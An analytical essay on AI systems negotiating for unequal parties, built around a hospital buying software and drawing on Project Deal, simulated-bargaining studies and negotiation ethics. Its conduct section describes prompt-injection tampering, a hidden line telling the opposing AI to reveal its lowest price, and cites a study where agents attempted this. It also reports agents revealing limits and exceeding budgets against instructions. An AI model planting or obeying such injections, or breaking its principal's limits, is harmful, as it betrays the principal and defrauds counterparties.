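# How an AI advocate should act when the two sides' AIs are unequal

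## AI advocates and the gap between them

An AI advocate is an AI system that advises or acts for one party against another party whose interests differ. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the person or organisation on the other side is the counterparty. If both sides use an AI advocate, there are four actors: two principals and their AIs. For example, a hospital might use an AI to buy software from a vendor that uses another AI to sell it. The hospital's counterparty is the vendor, not the vendor's AI. This distinction matters because the vendor bears the consequences when its AI blunders, and its staff may learn of the blunder only once the contract is in force.

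Each side chooses its own AI, so the two are often unequal. The vendor may use the newest model, while the hospital uses a cheaper one that came with its accounting software. The capability gap is the difference in quality between the two AIs, insofar as it affects the result.

### From private advice to closing the deal

Some AI advocates have no contact with the other side. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain of clients who consult AI about their own lawsuits, come away with unrealistic expectations and second-guess their counsel. The opposing party deals only with the client and the lawyer, and may never find out that an AI influenced the client's refusals to settle.

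Other AI advocates act for their principals within limits the principals set. Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026) that AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, now lets a company give AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) a budget and rules about which purchases need a person's approval. A customer can require human approval for every purchase or let the agent buy certain categories of product alone. An executive at Vanta, a compliance software firm, told Shao that agents would take over more small, high-volume purchases, but that deals of seven figures or more would always involve a human. A hospital's software contract for less than 100,000 dollars falls well below that threshold.

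Companies have also gone further by letting AIs haggle. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AIs for both buyers and sellers traded employees' real belongings without anyone approving the deals.

How much authority users should give an AI advocate is unsettled. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The company has looked at having the user confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow in a document similar to a power of attorney. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with the user during a negotiation, and how suspicious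 it should be of other AIs without becoming "paranoid".

### The hospital example

Suppose the hospital wants software that schedules its operating theatres. All figures in this example are in thousands of dollars. The hospital would pay up to 100, and the vendor would sell for 60 or more. These are their reservation prices, meaning the worst price each would still accept.

A party's reservation price depends on what it will do if the talks fail, which negotiation textbooks call its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Suppose the hospital could buy a rival product for 90, and the vendor's product is worth 10 more to it than the rival's. The hospital should then pay at most 100. The vendor's reservation price is 60, the cost of installing and supporting the software, because it has no other customer waiting and would only save that money by walking away. Folberg, Golann and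 colleagues (2010), in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting*, reprint a similar calculation by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin, in which a buyer who could get another catering business for $190,000, but prefers the one on offer by $10,000, has a reservation price of $200,000.

The gap between the two reservation prices is the surplus, here 100 − 60 = 40. A deal at price *p* gives the hospital 100 − *p* and the vendor *p* − 60. These amounts always add up to 40, so the price affects only how the two sides split the surplus.

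| Price | Hospital's gain | Vendor's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 35 | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 5 | 35 |

At all three prices, both sides do better than they would without a deal. Even at 95, the hospital is 5 better off than if it bought the rival's product. At 105 it would be 5 worse off, and Korobkin treats accepting such a deal as the most elementary error a negotiator can make. An advocate can also fail by missing the deal, which costs the two principals a combined 40. Some of these failures are much more serious than others, and a weak AI may be prone to one but not another.

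Neither side knows the other's limit. The hospital's advocate knows its own limit is 100 but has to guess the vendor's, which is 60. Much of bargaining is making such guesses and trying to influence the other side's. Real contracts also cover support hours, data rights and exit terms, so in practice each side has a limit on the whole package rather than on a single number.

The same terms fit a lawsuit, where the usual alternative to settling is a trial. Korobkin's example is a plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning $100,000. The expected value of the trial is $75,000, but after allowing for legal fees, strain and the risk of losing, the plaintiff might accept any settlement above $50,000. If the defendant would pay up to $80,000 to avoid the trial, there is a surplus of $30,000. But if an AI persuades the plaintiff that the case cannot be lost, the plaintiff's reservation price may rise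 above $80,000, making a settlement impossible even though the case hasn't changed. This is probably what the lawyers in Law360's article are encountering.

### What makes one AI advocate better than another

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) divide the quality of an AI agent into core intelligence, speed, reliability, the use of outside tools, and disposition (its behavioural tendencies). They treat the number of agents a user can run as a separate advantage. Their list describes the agent itself, but for a negotiation it is more useful to compare agents on each part of the job, and there are roughly five parts.

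An AI advocate first needs knowledge of what comparable hospitals pay, what a clause about data export commits the buyer to, and which discounts vendors grant near the end of a quarter. Much of this is already in any strong model, but unpublished prices are not.

Preparation and search are the work done before the first offer. Korobkin separates research into one's own alternatives from research into the other side's. If the hospital's advocate canvasses the market and finds that the rival would drop its price from 90 to 75, the hospital's reservation price falls from 100 to 85. The surplus shrinks to 25, the hospital would now reject a price of 95, and an even split would land at 72.5 instead of 80. Speed and numbers matter most here, because a hospital that can review only one supplier has no other to bargain with. The head of Drata, another compliance firm, told Shao that vetting one supplier's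 security can involve 50 to 60 separate checks, which took weeks by hand and take an agent minutes.

The AIs can also differ in how well they read the opponent. If the hospital offers 70, then 84, then 91, then 95, the shrinking steps suggest a limit near 100. A strong AI on the vendor's side will infer this and hold out, while a weaker one may take the 91.

Persuasion is the ability to move the other side by argument, framing and tone. It is less clear which disposition makes an agent persuasive. Sharp and colleagues suggest that an aggressive one can help in negotiation, but Colliander cites experiments at MIT Sloan in which warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. The experiments deserve more weight because Sharp and colleagues offer their suggestion only as an illustration.

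The last part of the job is resisting error and manipulation. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a user who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900, apparently content with a discount from $1,000. Even an unskilled opponent can profit from such an error. These errors seem to become less common as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain negotiations in which delay made a deal worth less to both sides. The most basic models accepted loss-making contracts 22.4% of the time, the middle tier 0.6% of the time, and the flagship models never. Without that time pressure, the basic models still accepted such contracts 16.5% of the time, and the other two tiers never did.

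These abilities need not improve together, as Sharp and colleagues note about their own list. The hospital's AI might know more about software contracts than the vendor's and still be easier to persuade. So "the stronger AI" means the one whose strengths matter most to the deal at hand. A weaker AI may therefore avoid every outright blunder, such as accepting 105, and still repeatedly end up at 95.

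### Gaps that exist without AI

A hospital that pays 95 may do so because its old system is about to fail or it has no other supplier, rather than because the seller has a better AI. Differences in money, information and alternatives can matter more than skill. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) quotes the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who estimated that bringing in another bidder early is worth about 50 percent, while bargaining better at the end is worth 1 or 2 percent. This is one practitioner's rough estimate, and the ratio may not carry over to a flagship model facing a free one, because both sides in a takeover hire excellent lawyers and so differ little in skill.

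Tests with AI negotiators show that a side with the stronger bargaining position can still do badly if its AI negotiates poorly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of simulated house sales, varied the two sides' circumstances. A weak buyer, for example, was described in the prompt as having small children in an apartment, a spouse pressing for a move and no other house in view. The study reports that one small model, GPT-4o-mini, did poorly as a seller even when its side had the advantage.

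An advocate can also know too little about its own principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and agents then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. The hospital could create the same problem by sending in an excellent AI without telling it that the hospital can do without the most expensive module.

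One way to isolate the effect of the capability gap is to change only the AIs and hold everything else fixed. If two equally good AIs would settle at 80, and the vendor's stronger AI gets 90, then 10 of the price is due to the gap. If equally good AIs would also settle at 90, the better AI has added nothing and the vendor's advantage comes from something else. These advantages are not fully separable, because an AI that is better at searching finds better alternatives, and richer organisations can buy better AIs. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than the inequalities people already live with. But a norm for AI advocates can at most govern how the AIs use their own advantage, so it can't be expected to fix other disadvantages, such as the hospital having only one supplier.

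### Five kinds of conduct

The better AI advocate can gain an advantage for its side in ways that differ morally and legally. The hospital's advocate provides an example of each.

- Withholding is not revealing something true, without saying anything false. The advocate keeps quiet about the hospital's willingness to pay 100.
- Bluffing is making a statement or a move meant to make the other side misjudge one's limits or intentions. The advocate lets a week pass before it answers, although the hospital is eager to sign, so that the vendor will fear losing the sale.
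- Lying is asserting something one knows to be false. The advocate writes that a rival has offered equivalent software for 70, when no rival has.
- Using a known mistake is profiting from an error that the advocate has noticed and the other side has not. The vendor's AI leaves the yearly support fee out of its total, and the advocate sees the omission and accepts at once.
- Tampering is making the other side's AI stop serving its own principal, instead of persuading it. The advocate hides a line in the hospital's requirements document that instructs the vendor's AI to disclose its lowest acceptable price.

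Human negotiators learn some of this as ordinary craft. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises them to hold off on revealing even a strong walk-away alternative, and warns that the other side has every incentive to disparage it. Tampering isn't an established part of that craft, but AI agents have tried it. Colliander describes a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, led by Michelle Vaccaro, in which one agent tried to trick the other into giving up private information through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in what looks like ordinary text. Unlike an argument, which the vendor's AI can weigh against the vendor's interests, a planted instruction is an attempt to make the AI act without weighing them.

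The categories sometimes overlap. If the hospital can pay more than 80, "The hospital cannot go above 80" is both a bluff and a lie. Silence can be either withholding or the use of a known mistake. A hospital's AI that keeps its price limit private is withholding, because the vendor still understands its own offer. If the vendor's AI forgot the support fee, the vendor misunderstands its own offer, and a hospital's AI that notices and says nothing is using that mistake. A vendor's decision to stop supporting the software next year is a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable party deciding whether to agree. Hiding it is more serious than hiding a price limit.

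### Two situations

Suppose the vendor's AI is stronger. It has worked out that the hospital would probably pay up to 100, and the price is drifting towards 95. The hospital's AI has to protect the hospital from an opponent it cannot out-argue, and it could easily use its lack of skill as an excuse to bluff or lie.

In the reverse case, the hospital's advocate is the stronger AI. It could push the price down to 62, the vendor's AI has just left a fee out of its quote, and nobody at the vendor is watching. The advocate has to decide how much of the 40 it may take, whether to point out the error, and whether to tell the vendor how unequal the two AIs are. Its principal is still the hospital, which still wants the lowest price it can get.

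## How much a stronger AI changes the result

Project Deal, Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, also tested how much the choice of model matters. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became their agents' instructions, and the agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Anthropic's Slack.

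Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, decided which goods changed hands. Participants answered a survey before learning which run was real and how the runs differed. Chance decided who got which model, so pushier people choosing Opus can't explain the results.

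### What Opus gained over Haiku

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. In the two mixed runs, 44 items sold once through each model, and Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average. Anthropic used all 782 sales from the four runs to estimate the effects of the seller's and the buyer's model separately. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. All of these differences are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. Opus also seemed about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but that result narrowly missed significance.

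The average price was $20.05, so having the better model was worth roughly an eighth of that. If the same proportion held for the hospital's software, a vendor with the better AI would raise the price from 80 to 90 and halve the hospital's gain.

In Anthropic's most striking example, a broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The typical gap is far smaller. In another published comparison, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. For the same item, however, the estimated effect of the buyer's model is $2.45. The rest of the difference probably reflects which goods the agents happened to trade.

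The experiment has other limits. Nobody carried out the deals in the mixed runs, the volunteers were colleagues, and the price estimates cover only items that sold. Anthropic also notes that if Opus found better trading opportunities, the estimates may overstate its effect on prices. That matters little to the principal, because finding a more eager buyer is part of an advocate's job.

### The losing side did not notice

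Survey participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus had made for them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank their bundles of purchases and sales from each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

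With only 28 people, the ranking can't rule out a real preference for Opus. The 11 weren't necessarily mistaken either, since someone might reasonably prefer the run in which they got the item they wanted, even if it cost a few dollars more. The fairness ratings are more informative, because participants saw their results from all four runs and still judged the two models' deals equally fair.

The hospital would have much less information. It would see one contract at 95, below its limit of 100, and would have no parallel run in which it paid 80 for comparison. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a deal was even, and a norm that relies on the weaker side to object would seldom help that side.

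### A better model or better instructions

Telling a weak AI to be tougher may not get its principal a better price. In Project Deal, one participant asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less than other buyers.

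These participants chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic had more control in Project Swap, the book-trading experiment with employees from six offices. After the original trades, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, varying the models and instructions itself. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Toughness may also reduce the number of deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warm agents reached agreement more often in a competition of 180,000 negotiations.

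Simulated supply contracts gave a different result. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, how patient the prompt told the agent to be had the strongest influence on how the two sides split the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation that the study could explain. The study separates this prompted patience from what delay really costs the principal. For example, a hospital that needs its software next month can still tell its agent to bargain as though it could wait a year. More patience wasn't always better, and the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

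The two findings are compatible because an instruction to be aggressive mostly affects how an agent talks and its opening offer, while an instruction about patience affects which offers it accepts, and in this simulation waiting cost money. So a principal with a weaker model can probably gain more by telling it when to accept an offer than by telling it to sound tough. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

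### Weak sellers and weak buyers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used simulated sales to measure the financial effect of a gap between stronger and weaker AIs. Nine models bargained with one another, and with copies of themselves, over the prices of 50 products (electronic devices, vehicles and real estate). The researchers gave both AIs the retail price. They also gave the seller an estimated wholesale cost and the buyer a budget, set at one of five levels from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale.

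Their main measure is the price reduction rate, the discount as a share of the retail price:

price reduction rate = (retail price − price paid) ÷ retail price

If the vendor lists its software at 120 and sells it for 90, the rate is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. A high rate is good for the buyer and bad for the seller.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much users lose when their models are unequal, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which all seven pairings had reached a deal.

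| Buyer's AI | Seller's AI | Discount from retail | Price compared with two strong AIs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
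| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

The percentages for sellers' losses measure the fall in price, though Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI both describe them as lost profit. Profit falls by a much larger percentage. Suppose two equal AIs would settle the hospital's contract at 80. A price 14.1% lower is about 69, which cuts the vendor's gain from 20 to about 9. A price 2.1% higher is just under 82, which cuts the hospital's gain from 20 to about 18.

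The same asymmetry appears across the wider set of models. GPT-3.5 was a weak seller and conceded a similar discount to almost every buyer; changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points.

The set-up probably explains part of this. Both sides start from a known retail price, and a competent seller concedes little of it. DeepSeek-R1 gave up only 6.1% to an equally strong buyer. A weak buyer facing such a seller can lose only that 6.1% unless it pays more than retail, whereas a weak seller can lower its price all the way to its costs. Second-hand goods have no such reference price, and in Project Deal the better model was worth almost as much to a buyer ($2.45) as to a seller ($2.68). A hospital buying software that has no public price list should therefore not rely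 much on the 2% figure.

The table also leaves out failed negotiations, and counting them changes the ranking of the models. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as buyer and as seller, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 got slightly worse prices but closed more sales, and it earned the largest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5. A vendor with many customers may prefer an AI like GPT-4.1, while a hospital whose old system is failing has even more reason to avoid a failed negotiation.

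GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 are now very old models, and DeepSeek-R1 is no longer a leading one, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products. Yale University has analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). Yale did not name the models or the winner in its announcement.

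### How the weaker side loses money

One common way to lose is to reveal the principal's limit. Zhu and colleagues told buyers not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models avoided overpaying in this way. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers running on three of the four models often disclosed their reservation prices early, against their instructions. Stronger models can also make this mistake. In one of Project Deal's all-Opus runs, the agent that bought the folding bicycle had announced that it had up to $100 to spend. This did limited harm because every participant had the same $100, but a hospital's agent that volunteers its limit of 100 tells the vendor the most it can charge.

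Weak opening offers cost money as well. In Project Deal, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. A high opening price doesn't have to scare buyers away if the seller is willing to lower it later. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 opened as a seller at about three times its cost, while other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded more than any other seller and reached agreement most often, in 95.6% of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little and took 72.6% of the surplus, but had the lowest seller deal rate, 91.7%. These patterns depend on the set-up, since o3 closed relatively few deals in Zhu and colleagues' shops.

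*LLM Rationalis?* found a more rigid pattern. In its basic version of the house sale, the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human pairs typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each bargaining against itself, typically settled at $225,000, so the seller got none of the $10,000 surplus. With all four models, the buyer opened at $225,000. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they gave the buyer a target of $225,000, at least in the versions with unequal circumstances. Even so, a seller using one of these models could lose the whole surplus to a buyer whose AI is no stronger.

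Some agents settle too early. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded more readily than any other model in the bilateral trade study and kept the smallest share of the surplus, 24.3%. At that share, the hospital would pay about 90. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget instead of pressing for a better one. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the most and least favourable budget levels. Part of that difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount or exceed its budget. But a large budget may also make an agent less inclined to haggle.

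The worst errors are those in which an AI breaks its principal's limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B went below cost in 7.9% of cases. Many of these errors came from tests in which the buyer's budget was deliberately set too low for any acceptable deal. Bargaining skill and respect for limits were not closely related. For example, o3 exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%.

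An agent that breaks its limit is at least easy to catch, since ordinary software can block any purchase above 100. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats an automatic profit check as the essential safeguard for its weakest models, but a price of 95 would pass such a check.

Both principals can also lose through delay. In the same study, agents took almost three rounds on average to reach a deal, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the best achievable surplus, depending on how costly waiting was. For the hospital and the vendor, that would be about 8 to 14 of their 40. In an extreme case that Zhu and colleagues observed, weak buyers kept asking for reductions after the seller had named its final price, until the negotiation ran out of rounds. A better AI that recognises when to stop can help both sides.

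### Lawsuits and large contracts

Most of these experiments give each AI a reservation price and then have the two haggle. In a lawsuit, the AI may help determine that price. Suppose a stronger AI finds a precedent that raises the chance of Korobkin's plaintiff winning $100,000 from 75% to 85%. The expected value of a trial rises by $10,000 before anyone has made an offer, so the plaintiff can hold out for a higher settlement. Experiments that fix the price in advance don't measure this advantage, so they may understate how much a stronger AI helps in litigation.

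The experiments may also overstate the effect of a stronger AI. Project Deal's agents never checked with their principals, whereas a lawyer will usually advise on a settlement offer and the client must agree to it. If talks fail, a judge or jury who has heard both sides decides the case. These people can catch a large mistake, such as accepting half of what a claim is worth. They are less likely to notice that a stronger opposing AI has reduced an acceptable settlement by 10%. We can't tell from the experiments whether the advantages they leave out or the human checks they lack matter more.

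Large contracts also differ from sales of used goods in that the parties bargain over much more than price. The hospital may care a lot about getting its data back when the contract ends, which the vendor can easily provide, and the vendor may want a longer term. A better AI on either side could spot that trade and increase the total gain, in which case the side with the weaker AI might do better than it would have against an equally weak opponent. An experiment in which the two sides only divide a fixed amount can't show this.

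*PieArena* (2026) moves closer to real business by using negotiation cases from business schools. It includes more than 25,000 negotiations between AIs and 167 sessions with people. According to its title, frontier agents have reached the level of MBA students. Each case still comes with a formula that gives the exact value of every outcome to each party. The hospital has no such formula and may not learn for years what its exit clause was worth.

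### Whether the gap closes as models improve

Outright blunders should become rare, judging by the better models' record in the supply-chain simulations. If a cheap model in 2027 is as reliable as a flagship model was in 2026, the hospital's AI won't agree to 105.

The split of the surplus may not even out in the same way. Unlike full marks in an exam, the larger share of a deal can go to only one side. *PieArena* makes the related point that a test that ranks models by direct competition is harder to exhaust than a fixed set of questions, because the opponents improve too. If both AIs get better at reading offers and timing concessions, the one that is ahead may stay ahead.

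The evidence on model size is similar. Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that the larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers. *LLM Rationalis?* concludes that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but it compared four small models, each playing only against itself, so it can't show which of two unequal models would win.

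Specialised training can enable a generally weaker model to bargain better than a stronger one. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to bargain as a buyer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Here the score was based on the deals the model made. Against a GPT-5.4 seller that was not used in training, the model scored 0.41 on a measure of how much surplus the buyer captured, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 as the buyer against the same seller. The trained model never went over budget.

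So the stronger advocate does not have to be the newest or largest model, and GPT-5.4 still had a lot of room to improve at bargaining. A vendor that negotiates thousands of similar contracts has the data and the motive to train a specialist, while a hospital that buys scheduling software once in ten years has neither. Better general-purpose models may not make up the difference. But a model of this size is fairly cheap to run, and a purchasing association could train one for all its member hospitals. That could shrink the gap even while vendors kept the more powerful general models.

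A more direct test would repeat Project Deal every year with the best and the smallest models available that year. If the difference in prices fell from one year to the next, the gap would be closing. None of these experiments has tracked the gap over time.

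## What an advocate owes its own side and the other side

Much like a human agent, an AI advocate owes it to its principal to pursue the principal's interests, keep the principal's secrets, stay within its instructions and report truthfully on what it did. People disagree far more about what it owes the counterparty. That disagreement matters more when one side's AI is stronger, because the stronger AI can take much of the counterparty's gain without the counterparty noticing.

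### The argument from a fair contest

The best-known argument for caring only about one's own side comes from the courts. Lord Brougham, who defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, said that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", his client. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall explained in *Professional Responsibility: Report of the Joint Conference* (1958) why this partiality might serve the truth. A judge who investigates alone tends to form a theory early and fit later evidence to it. Two committed advocates keep the judge from settling on a theory before hearing the best case for each side.

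Suppose the hospital and the vendor end up in court over a failed installation. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The hospital's advocate presents only what favours the hospital.
2. The vendor's advocate finds and presents what the hospital's advocate left out.
3. The judge weighs both cases, so the decision takes account of everything important.
4. Neither advocate therefore needs to look after the other side, beyond the duties that courts impose directly.

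A negotiation has no judge, but each side can refuse a deal. The vendor turns down anything below 60 and the hospital anything above 100, so any deal they reach leaves both better off. Each side also knows its own needs best. At most, the negotiation makes the price fair in the sense that both sides had a real chance to press their case. It doesn't show that 80 is the correct price, because no fact settles the price the way facts can settle who broke a contract.

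An advocate can claim that its partiality helps the judge find the truth only if the other side also has a competent advocate. Suppose that ten good points favour each party in the lawsuit and that a competent AI finds nine of them. With two competent AIs, the judge hears nine points from each side. If the vendor's AI finds only four, the judge hears nine against four, and an evenly balanced case looks like an easy win for the hospital. Any further effort by the hospital's advocate makes the imbalance worse.

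In a negotiation, the damage depends on how the weaker AI fails. If it bargains badly but never exceeds its limit, it still protects its principal from a deal worse than no deal. It loses that protection if it overlooks a missing fee or misreads a clause, because its principal never really agreed to what the contract contains.

The argument for one-sided loyalty requires an opponent good enough to notice the main points, but not an equal one. As its defenders can point out, human advocates have never been equal either, though professions try to guarantee that minimum. Colliander reports that after Project Swap, Anthropic's researchers drew a comparison with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the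 agent has understood its client. Without such a minimum, an AI advocate has no general reason to assume that the opposing AI can look after its own side.

### Business as poker

The business writer Albert Carr defended much rougher conduct in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968). He compared business to poker, where players hide their strength and mislead one another, and nobody thinks less of them for it because the game has its own ethics. Carr argued that an executive who stays within the law may likewise mislead competitors and customers, and that one who insists on applying private morality at work will tend to lose. On this view, a vendor whose AI gets 95 out of the hospital has played the game better.

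The poker analogy is weakest on consent. A poker player chooses to sit down, knows the rules and can leave. The hospital needs scheduling software, and its staff may not know that an AI is bargaining for the vendor. Carr relied on the British statesman Henry Taylor's remark that a falsehood stops being one once everyone understands that nobody expects the truth, but both sides have to share that understanding. In Project Deal, people rated the deals made by the weaker and the stronger model as equally fair, so many of them probably didn't know that the negotiation was unequal.

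Carr accepted limits beyond the written rules. A player who gets the others drunk may break no rule of poker, but Carr thought serious players would rightly frown on it. Tampering with the other side's AI looks very similar. Facing a weaker AI is more like playing an opponent who arrived drunk. The analogy gives the counterparty little protection in that case, since poker players take money from weak opponents all the time. Anyone who thinks an advocate should hold back against a weaker AI needs a reason that doesn't come from poker.

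### Roles as excuses

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum denies that taking on a professional role can by itself make a wrong act permissible. One of his test cases is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and later the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. Sanson could argue, as many professionals do, that society needs the role, that somebody has to fill it, and that he didn't choose the victims, but a defence that excused him would excuse almost anything.

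Applbaum also criticizes the habit of renaming an act. A lawyer who misleads a jury has still misled it, even if the lawyer calls this advocacy rather than deception.

Roles sometimes change what people may do, as when a boxer hits an opponent. Applbaum argues, broadly, that the people on the receiving end must have accepted the practice or have good reason to accept it. A vendor with a competent AI has good reason to accept a practice in which each side looks after itself, because it benefits from the same freedom. It has much less reason to accept a practice that lets the hospital's advocate profit from any malfunction it spots in the vendor's AI. Saying that the vendor has its own AI is therefore the kind of excuse Applbaum rejects.

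The strongest objection is that the hospital also has a claim on its advocate. It has relied on the advocate, perhaps paid for it, and told it things in confidence. An advocate that softened its position whenever it felt sorry for the other side would betray that trust. So Applbaum's argument supports limits on what the advocate does to the vendor, but it doesn't require the advocate to be neutral.

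### Competing without exploiting market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath draws those limits from the purpose of markets. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society lets firms compete so hard because competition tends to produce efficient results, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This works only under certain conditions. For example, buyers must know what they are buying, and no firm may have too much power over prices. When such a condition fails, which economists call a market failure, a firm can profit without creating anything of value. Heath concludes that firms should not exploit these failures, even where the law allows it.

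Suppose the vendor plans to stop supporting its software next year, so the most the hospital should pay is 50 instead of 100. The vendor hides the plan, the hospital's weak AI doesn't ask, and they agree on 80. The vendor gains 80 − 60 = 20 and the hospital loses 80 − 50 = 30, so together they are 10 worse off than without a deal. Heath's principle rules out this kind of profit.

The principle gives much less guidance on ordinary haggling. If the software is sound, the two sides gain 40 in total whether the price is 65 or 95, so a stronger AI that pushes the price to 95 causes no inefficiency. That is a serious gap for anyone who thinks the division of the gain can itself be unfair. Abraham Singer argues in *Justice Failure* (2018) that Heath's approach leaves equality to the state, and that businesses may acquire duties where the state fails to secure it. But an AI advocate that tried to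 act on such duties would have to work out which side deserved more, usually from very little information.

### Leaving inequality to institutions

The best argument for leaving unequal strength to institutions is that an advocate knows too little about the other side to correct for it fairly. An advocate negotiating for a hospital may be able to tell that the vendor's AI is weak, but it can't easily tell whether the vendor is a struggling start-up or a rich company that spent little on its AI. If it makes a concession out of sympathy, it gives away the hospital's money, possibly to someone who needs it less. Voluntary restraint would also put the clients of scrupulous advocates at a disadvantage, which a rule for all advocates would avoid.

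Sharp and colleagues, who approach the problem from the institutional side, use "agentic inequality" to mean the gaps in power and results that can open up when some people have fewer or worse AI agents than others, or none. They think this differs from earlier digital divides because a user can delegate work to many agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and because the agents compete directly with one another. A shopper with a slow computer in 2005 was at a disadvantage, but did not have to negotiate the price with the shop's computer.

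No one has settled what a fair distribution of agents would be. Societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers, and Sharp and colleagues ask whether the scale and autonomy of agents call for a stricter standard. They consider "universal basic agency" one promising idea. It treats access to a good enough agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their other aims. This would supply the minimum that the argument from a fair contest requires, but it would not make the two sides equal, because richer users could still have better agents or more of them.

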